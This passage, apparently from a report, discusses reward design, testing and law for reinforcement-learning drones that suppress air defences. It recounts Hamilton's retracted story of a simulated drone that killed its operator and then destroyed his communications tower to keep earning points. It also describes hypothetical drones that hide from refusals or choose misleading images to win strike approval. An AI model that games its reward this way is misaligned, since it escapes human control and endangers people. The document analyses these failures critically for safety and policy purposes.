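Chance also distorts what an agent learns. A missile can miss from a good position or hit from a bad one, so an agent rewarded for winning will learn to avoid the good shot and repeat the bad one, at least until it has seen many more fights. Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2015), in *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*, proposed rewarding the agent for each missile's *probability of kill*, the chance that it would destroy its target when it arrived.

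During training, the missiles did no damage, so a fight could continue after the first one arrived. If the first missile had a 10% chance of a kill, the team that fired it earned 0.1 points, leaving 0.9 to be earned. A second missile with an 80% chance then earned 80% of the remainder, or 0.72. Early shots could therefore earn the most, which is appropriate because the first hit in a real fight may end it.

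*Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020) compared this reward with two others over 75,000 simulated fights, in which two learning aircraft fought one that followed a script. The learning aircraft were trained to choose among hand-written rules, not to invent maneuvers.

| Reward | Fights won after training |
|---|---|
| Winning only | 63.5% |
| Winning, plus expert hints about missiles and time | 62.5% |
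| Probability of kill | 71.5% |

The expert hints brought no improvement, although they sound sensible. The small drop in wins was not statistically significant. Winning counted for three-quarters of the maximum reward, and the rest favored quick victories that used few missiles. A losing team earned some reward for surviving longer and firing more. Toubman notes that different weights might have worked better.

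Agents trained with the third reward won more fights mainly because it removed chance from the training feedback. It did not capture a commander's aims any better, and it required a probability that the simulator could calculate from the distance the missile had flown. An aircraft firing at what may be a decoy cannot calculate such a probability exactly, though a SEAD simulator could supply one in training.

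Toubman and colleagues meant their agents to be opponents in pilot training, which calls for realistic behavior. They also acknowledge that all three rewards favored optimal behavior instead, because it is easier to quantify. That choice was reasonable for comparing rewards, but it would be a poor way to build training opponents.

### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story about a badly designed reward concerns SEAD. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was* reproduces the society's account of his talk. Hamilton described a simulated drone that searched for SAM sites and a human operator who decided whether it could attack them. The drone earned points for destroying sites,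 so it missed out on points whenever the operator refused. "It killed the operator," he said. When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said the service had not conducted any such simulation. On 2 June the society published a correction in which Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*, rated the original claim false for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

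Hamilton withdrew the story himself, and there is no good reason to treat it as a report of something that happened. The War Zone wondered whether headquarters would necessarily know about an obscure test at Eglin Air Force Base, but Hamilton commanded a test group there.

Without the experiment, the story is only an argument about incentives, though part of it is sound. Suppose there are ten sites worth 10 points each and the operator refuses to approve attacks on three of them. A drone that obeys can earn 70 points and one that attacks every site can earn 100, so getting rid of the operator is worth up to 30 points. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator removes that incentive but leaves the communications tower unprotected, because penalties deter only the acts that someone has listed.

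The rest of the story would require some odd design choices. The simulator would have to include the operator and the tower as objects that weapons can destroy. The drone would need permission to fire at a missile site but not at its own side, and it would have to treat lost contact with the operator as permission. It would also have to try the attack by chance at least once during training, or it could never learn that the attack increased its reward. Researchers could build such a simulator cheaply and count how often training produced the behavior. Until someone does, Hamilton's "plausible" is a guess about how likely the behavior is.

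There is better evidence for the general tendency. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behavior and describes RL-trained models as "exceptionally prone" to exploiting their objectives and breaking the limits developers set.

Most cases are likely to be less dramatic than Hamilton's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that earns points for providing radio coverage and hovers near its users while its battery runs dangerously low. The same work recommends recording the real measures of success separately from the reward, so that designers notice when the two move in opposite directions.

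If the drone earned points only for sites that the operator approved, it would not gain points by silencing the operator. But the drone would then be rewarded for getting approval, and if it chose which pictures to send, it could learn to send the ones in which a doubtful target looked most like a launcher.

### Hard limits

The War Zone asked why anyone would use points to protect friendly forces when a geofence, a boundary that the drone's software enforces, could completely rule out attacks on them. This is a good answer to Hamilton's story, because separate software that controls the weapon can block its release inside a marked area, however many points an attack there would earn.

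Such a block still depends on accurate information. A geofence is defined by coordinates, so a drone that has lost GPS and drifted several hundred meters may apply it in the wrong place. A ban on attacking ambulances works only if the drone recognizes an ambulance. Someone also has to remember to protect the communication tower as well as the operator.

Designers can also put limits into the training. In a common form of *constrained reinforcement learning*, the agent maximizes its reward while keeping the average number of violations under a limit:

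$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[K] \leq d$$

$R$ is the total reward from a mission, $K$ is the number of violations and $d$ is the limit on the average of $K$. The limit is in violations per mission, which makes it easier to discuss with a commander than a penalty in points. But because it applies to an average, a policy can commit ten violations in 1,000 missions and still comply if $d$ is 0.01. If $d$ is zero and the sensors are imperfect, the safest policy may be never to fire. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* tests constraints as a remedy for policies that exploit their reward, but in a toy cleaning task on a grid, where the designers can define every violation exactly.

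### Learning from people's choices

Instead of asking officers for numbers, researchers can show them pairs of simulated missions and ask which went better. They then fit a reward that predicts the answers, often with this formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the fitted rewards for the two missions. If officers choose mission A over mission B 73% of the time, $R_A$ should be about 1 point higher than $R_B$. With enough comparisons, researchers can estimate the rate at which officers trade aircraft against missile sites, even if none of the officers could state it.

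Luck can mislead officers as easily as it misled the Dutch agents. A reckless attack that happened to succeed may look better than a careful one that failed. Showing officers the average result of 100 runs would help, but it would take longer and hide details they might object to.

In another method, the agent infers the reward by watching experts. Toubman warns that it may infer the wrong goal. If a pilot turns away from a missile site because fuel is low, the agent may conclude that the site was too dangerous to attack. A related method, *inverse reward design*, treats the designer's reward as evidence of the intended goal that is reliable only in conditions like those of training, and makes the agent more cautious elsewhere. Caution suits a self-driving car, which can slow down. But a missile crew often wants attackers to be cautious, so it could protect its airspace by behaving in ways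 the agent didn't encounter in training.

Commanders normally express their aims in words. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (2022) describes a method that turns players' descriptions of their plans in the board game Risk into goals and constraints, such as "I must not have troops on Red". The researchers built a simulator for training agents under such constraints but left the training to future work. Risk is also an unusually simple setting, because every territory has a name and everyone can see the troops. If a commander ordered a corridor kept open "without losing too many aircraft", someone would still have to decide how many losses were acceptable.

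### A person who approves each strike

Since a reward may not be fully reliable, a person can check each attack before it happens. This is a sensible safeguard whether or not the law requires it, because an operator can notice an ambulance that the reward doesn't account for. It works only if the operator has a communications link, has enough time to judge the attack and is willing to reject it.

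The connection is likely to fail near an enemy that jams radio links. If the drone treats silence as a refusal, the enemy can stop every attack by jamming. If it treats silence as consent, the operator can't stop an attack once the link is lost. Treating silence as consent would also revive Hamilton's problem in a milder form. A drone that earned points for every site could learn, without attacking anyone, to fly behind hills where no refusal could reach it. As a compromise, the operator could approve an attack before the link fails, but by the time the drone arrives the launcher may have left and a civilian truck may be parked in its place.

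Operators have little time to decide, even with a good link. Serbian radars in 1999 sometimes transmitted for only 20 seconds, so an operator who needs 30 seconds to examine such a target would approve the attack after the radar had gone silent. One person supervising ten drones, each needing a decision every two minutes, has 12 seconds per decision. The War Zone expects militaries to increasingly see the operator as a hindrance for reasons like these. Militaries could approve a type of target and an area in advance, as Harpy's users do, but then nobody examines the individual strike.

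Undue trust is harder to notice because everything appears to be working. In an example with invented numbers, a drone proposes 200 targets and 10 are wrong. An operator who checks carefully catches 80% of the errors, so 2 wrong strikes go ahead. Engineers then improve the software until only 2 of 200 proposals are wrong. After weeks of correct proposals, the operator starts approving them by habit and catches only 20% of the errors. The software now makes one-fifth as many errors, but wrong strikes fall only from 2 to an average of 1.6.

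An air force could measure this by slipping false targets into exercises and counting how many its operators reject. It would need to run the test late in a long shift, with each operator handling requests from several drones at once, because a fresh operator with one drone will nearly always do better.

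## What testing, law and policy require before use

An air force that slips false targets into an exercise gets a count of errors, and most other tests of a drone produce a count too. How much the count proves depends on the number of tests. Twenty safe missions, for instance, can still hide a loss rate of one in seven, and the same arithmetic works for any number. If a drone fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ unrelated missions, its chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when

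$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so after $n$ clean missions, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. To show that a drone attacks the wrong object less than once in 1,000 missions, they need about 3,000 missions without a single wrong attack. If the drone makes one such mistake along the way, they need about 4,700, and with two mistakes about 6,300.

The approximation is poor for very small numbers of tests. But even by the exact calculation, three flights without a failure, the number Saab flew with Centaur, would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%.

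At ten flights a day, 3,000 flights take 300 days, and they cover only the conditions in which the drone flew. Three kinds of terrain, day and night, jamming on and off, and three habits of missile crews make 36 combinations. Flying 3,000 times in each would take 108,000 flights, or about 30 years. Testers need fewer flights if performance changes gradually between conditions, because results in light rain then help predict results in heavy rain. But a learned policy's performance can change abruptly, as it did when the Go program KataGo, which otherwise played at a superhuman level, failed against opponents who built a ring of stones.

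The flights also have to be independent. Suppose an air force flies 100 missions over each of 30 arrangements of missile sites, all without a failure. If the drone's mistakes depend mainly on the arrangement, those 3,000 missions count as only 30 tests, and the failure rate on a new arrangement could be nearly 10%.

Testers can work out how much a simulator's omissions might matter, but they can't correct them by running more simulations. If an agent succeeds in 96% of 10,000 simulated missions, the margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points. But suppose one real mission in five involves something the simulator leaves out, such as a crew that tracks aircraft optically. Even if the 96% rate holds for the other missions, the real success rate could be as low as 77%, if the agent always fails when it meets the omitted condition, or as high as 97%, if it always succeeds.

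Retraining weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because 3,000 clean missions show only how the version that flew them performs. An update that teaches a drone to ignore a new decoy may also change how it behaves where there are no decoys, since the same network handles both. Engineers can rerun old missions with the new version to see whether old mistakes have returned, but the update may have introduced new mistakes elsewhere. If they have time for only 300 new missions and all are clean, they can claim a failure rate below 1%, but not the rate below 0.1% that 3,000 clean missions would support.

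An air force therefore cannot test each update for 300 days if it wants to update its drones every week to stay ahead of missile crews. One compromise is to freeze the software that recognizes targets and releases weapons, and retrain only the part that chooses routes. A bad update could still cause the loss of the drone, but it would be less likely to make the drone attack a civilian vehicle.

### Evidence beyond counting

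Testers normally start in a simulator, where crashes cost nothing. They then connect the drone's real computer and sensors to the simulator, fly on a range with simulated weapons, and finally use live ones. Running the real computer can expose the kind of tiny numerical differences that turned some of Lockheed's simulated dogfight wins into losses. For a SEAD drone, range tests would show how often it finds radar crews who are free to hide. Each stage costs more than the last, so testers run the fewest tests at the most realistic stages.

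Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures. If a drone fails once in 100,000 missions, 10,000 simulated missions have a 90% chance of showing no failure. Engineers can instead make rare conditions common in the simulator, then adjust the results to match how often those conditions really occur. Suppose a drone fails only when it meets a convincing decoy and loses GPS on the same flight. Each happens on 1% of flights, so both should happen on 1 in 10,000. The engineers raise each to 50%, so both occur in a quarter of the runs. If the drone fails in 40% of those runs, its estimated real failure rate is 0.4 × 1/10,000, or 4 in 100,000.

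The low failure rate the engineers calculated depends on how often the two conditions coincide, which the enemy can control. A missile crew with a decoy and a GPS jammer would use them together, and the failure rate against that crew would be 40%. For a SEAD drone, knowing that this combination causes failures is therefore more useful than knowing the overall rate.

Testers can also use RL to search for failures. In *adaptive stress testing*, an agent controls the drone's surroundings and is rewarded for causing a failure through a likely sequence of events. Researchers have used this method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. It can prove that a weakness exists, but finding none doesn't prove that the drone is sound, because the search may have missed one.

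*Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that a program obeys a rule for every input in a given range, including inputs that nobody has tested. In one simple method, engineers work through a network layer by layer, calculating upper and lower limits for each unit's output from the limits on its inputs. For example, if a unit computes $2x_1 - x_2$, with $x_1$ between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 0.5 and 1, its output must lie between −1 and 1.5.

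The limits soon become too loose to be useful. Suppose two units both copy an input between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The answer is always 0, but a method that tracks each unit separately gives only a range of −1 to 1. Exact methods avoid this by taking into account whether each unit is on or off. A network of 300 such units has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, although good software can rule out most of them without checking each one.

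In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University proved several rules for networks of that size, built to advise drones on avoiding collisions, and found a case that broke another rule. Each network had only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. If a SEAD drone had a small steering network of this kind, engineers might be able to prove that it never turns the drone toward a forbidden area when the drone is close to the edge. They could not prove that the drone's camera network never mistakes an ambulance for a launcher, because nobody can define "ambulance" as a range of pixel values. A proof about the steering network also would not cover a wrong position from the navigation system.

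*Runtime assurance* does not require anyone to understand the learned policy. A separate, simpler program watches the drone and takes over when it nears a set limit. F-16s have carried something similar since 2014, a system that pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground, and the X-62A had separate software to enforce its training rules. The safety program has to act early enough for its own maneuver to work. For a drone flying straight at the edge of a forbidden area, the distance it needs is

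$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{g\tan\varphi} + e$$

where $v$ is speed, $t$ is the delay before the turn starts, $g$ is gravity, $\varphi$ is the angle of bank and $e$ is the possible error in position. At 100 meters a second, with a delay of one second and a bank of 60°, the drone needs about 700 meters if GPS is accurate to 10 meters. After half an hour without GPS, the error could be 740 meters, and the distance grows to about 1,430 meters.

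A safety program that can override the learned policy is probably the most useful tool for a SEAD drone. It could keep the drone inside its assigned area and make it turn back with enough fuel, however badly the policy had learned. Evidence that the program works also remains valid after the policy is retrained, because the program itself doesn't change. But it can enforce only limits that engineers can measure, and the distance to a boundary is much easier to measure than the probability that a truck is civilian. The program also needs a safe fallback. Turning for home is safe over a training range, but in combat it may take the drone within range of a second missile battery.

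The remaining tool is a monitor that warns when the drone's observations look unlike its training data. A monitor that checks once a second makes 1,800 checks in a half-hour flight, so a 1% false alarm rate would produce 18 false alarms. It may also miss the most dangerous situation, because a silent crew in ambush gives the drone the same reading as an empty valley.

### A launcher beside an apartment building

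A drone that works as designed can still make an unlawful attack. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies to autonomous weapons. The law requires attackers to distinguish military from civilian targets, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions.

The legal rule of *distinction* allows attacks only on combatants, on civilians while they are taking part in the fighting, and on military objectives. If a drone has correctly identified a missile launcher, the launcher is a military objective. An airport radar is harder to classify because it is normally civilian but can become a military objective if it feeds aircraft positions to missile batteries. A drone's camera can't show where the radar sends its data, even when it identifies the radar correctly.

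*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The commander might expect a strike on this launcher to kill four residents. The advantage is large if 30 aircraft are about to fly past and small if headquarters has just canceled the raid, but the drone's view of the street is the same in both cases. The law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths would be excessive for a given number of aircraft protected, so a reward that subtracts a fixed number of points per civilian would not reproduce the judgment the law requires.

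*Precautions* include checking the target, choosing a weapon and a time that reduce the danger to civilians, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. SEAD offers unusually mild alternatives to a strike, such as jamming, which the commander has a strong reason to choose if it would protect the 30 aircraft just as well. The drone could also wait for the launcher to drive out of the street, if it has the fuel. A weapon that homes on radar signals needs particular care near houses, because it may come down somewhere else once the crew switches the radar off.

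Defenders must keep launchers away from densely populated areas as far as feasible, but the attacker's own obligations still apply if a crew hides among apartments.

None of this necessarily requires a person to approve every strike. A commander could make the judgment in advance for one hour over a stretch of empty desert, and it would probably still hold when the drone attacked. In a city, it could be out of date within minutes. According to A News, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that autonomous weapons make it hard to comply with the law because their effects are difficult to predict and limit. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments involved.

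### What the Pentagon and Britain require

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each strike.

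A Harpy-style drone that picks its own radar target would count as autonomous. A missile that homes on a radar its crew has selected would generally count as semi-autonomous. A learned policy that controls only when a jammer transmits selects no target to destroy, so it might fall outside the main requirements. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) wants the definitions updated instead of replaced, since there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

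The directive requires weapons to work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, it must be tested again. Trainers must also teach operators what the system cannot do, and its controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). A SEAD policy that had faced only scripted missile crews should not pass. These rules are demanding, but the directive sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of tests, so much depends on the people who apply it.

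The Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some defensive systems that operators supervise, including those that protect occupied bases and ships from sudden attack. An RL agent that helped a missile site shoot down drones might therefore avoid a review that the attacking drone had to pass. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Either no program had met the criteria or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify congressional committees within 30 days of granting a waiver and to give its reasons and the waiver's expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

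On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its autonomous weapons directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). One purpose was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised directive appears to be public.

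There is a reasonable case for moving faster, because a drone that spends a year in review may enter service with a policy trained against tactics that missile crews have already dropped. Annual reviews of the directive also make sense for a technology that changes this quickly. The danger is that officials save time by cutting tests. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that compressed testing or curtailed human judgment. Senators Coons and Reed proposed a stronger safeguard in the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would write review and verification requirements into law, so the Pentagon would need Congress to change them, whereas it can rewrite its directive on its own.

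In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks weapons tests, from 94 staff to 46, arguing that much of its work was redundant. The armed services still run their own tests, but the office exists to give Congress and the defense secretary a judgment independent of the services that want the weapons. Learned policies need more of that scrutiny than a conventional missile does, because testers must work out which old results still apply after every significant retraining.

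American targeting doctrine has moved toward more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, but warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. This assurance covers only the present, so it doesn't strictly conflict with the possible future the doctrine describes.

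Britain's equivalent rules cover military AI in general, not only weapons. The Ministry of Defence published them in November 2024 as JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, and they apply to a system from planning through use. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and projects with greater ethical risk need approval at a higher level. A separate British policy from 2022 rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

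The British approach has the advantage of clearly covering a SEAD drone's jamming or route-planning policy, even one that never chose a target. But "context-appropriate" leaves as much room for interpretation as the American "appropriate". Neither country has published a figure for how reliable such a drone must be, so an outsider could not use either country's policy to tell whether 300 missions without a failure were enough.

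### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that covers mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a non-binding set of "elements" for a future agreement. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the text's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and its restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch also reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening the text, which lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

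According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Ireland regretted that the group had dropped legal reviews of weapons after modification from its text, and Norway regretted that it had dropped human authorization for major changes to a weapon's mission and targets. These deletions matter for learned weapons because a country could follow the text, review a drone once and then retrain it every week without another review. France and the United States both listed the review of modified systems among the subjects for further work, so the question is still open.

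The group's main achievement was to agree on a description of the weapons it was discussing. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", while most states wanted it removed, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. A government might argue that a drone built to destroy radars is not lethal, even if the radar vehicle has a crew inside.

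The chair's explanation of the final wording makes such an argument harder. According to a United Nations transcript, he told delegates that the description depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed for. He also distinguished a category of targets from a specific group that people have chosen. A drone that searches for any radar of a listed type selects from a category, so it falls within the description. A drone that could attack only the vehicles of a battery officers had already identified would seem to fall outside it.

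Campaigners wanted the convention's review conference in November to turn the elements into a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee resolution.

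The conference ended early on 21 November without that mandate. It gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. That goes slightly further than their earlier mandate, which was to formulate elements of an instrument. Nearly 100 countries had pushed for binding rules soon, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" because a treaty remained possible, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

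### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the September meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and did not require constant human control. India opposed stigmatizing new technology and wanted more time for discussion.

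The best argument for this side is that the law regulates conduct, whatever the technology. A commander who launches a drone without being able to direct it at a military objective already risks making an indiscriminate attack, whether its software uses RL or a hand-written rule. A drone that waits for a launcher to leave a crowded street might also cause less harm than a frightened pilot who fires at once, but nobody has published tests showing that a learned SEAD policy behaves this way.

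Supporters of a treaty reply that engineers can't work out what to build from general duties. The law requires feasible precautions but does not specify how many tests a commander needs before trusting a drone near homes. Austria warned that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. States can also keep their legal reviews secret, so a government may declare a weapon lawful without showing anyone the evidence.

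The ICRC's proposals would leave considerable room for SEAD. The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* quotes ICRC official Cordula Droege as saying the aim is "not about banning all autonomous weapon systems". ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature". A missile launcher or fire-control radar fits that phrase. An airport radar that feeds data to a missile battery probably does not, because only its use makes it a military objective. An autonomous drone would then have to leave it to a weapon under closer human control.

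A third ICRC proposal, to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, would restrict RL much more. Negotiators would have to decide what "unpredictable" means for a policy whose designers can't fully explain its choices. If it meant that nobody could foresee each turn a weapon makes, the ban would cover almost any learned policy, including harmless ones. If it meant that the weapon might attack something outside its permitted targets and area, runtime assurance and thousands of tests could provide evidence of that risk. The second meaning is closer to the law's purpose, and a treaty that adopted it could also require new tests after retraining.

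Singapore objected that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that build and use these weapons. The 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines supports both sides of that argument. Governments negotiated it outside the weapons convention after talks there had produced only limits on mines. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn because of the threat from Russia. Stop Killer Robots has named the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, as a possible forum if the Geneva talks fail again.
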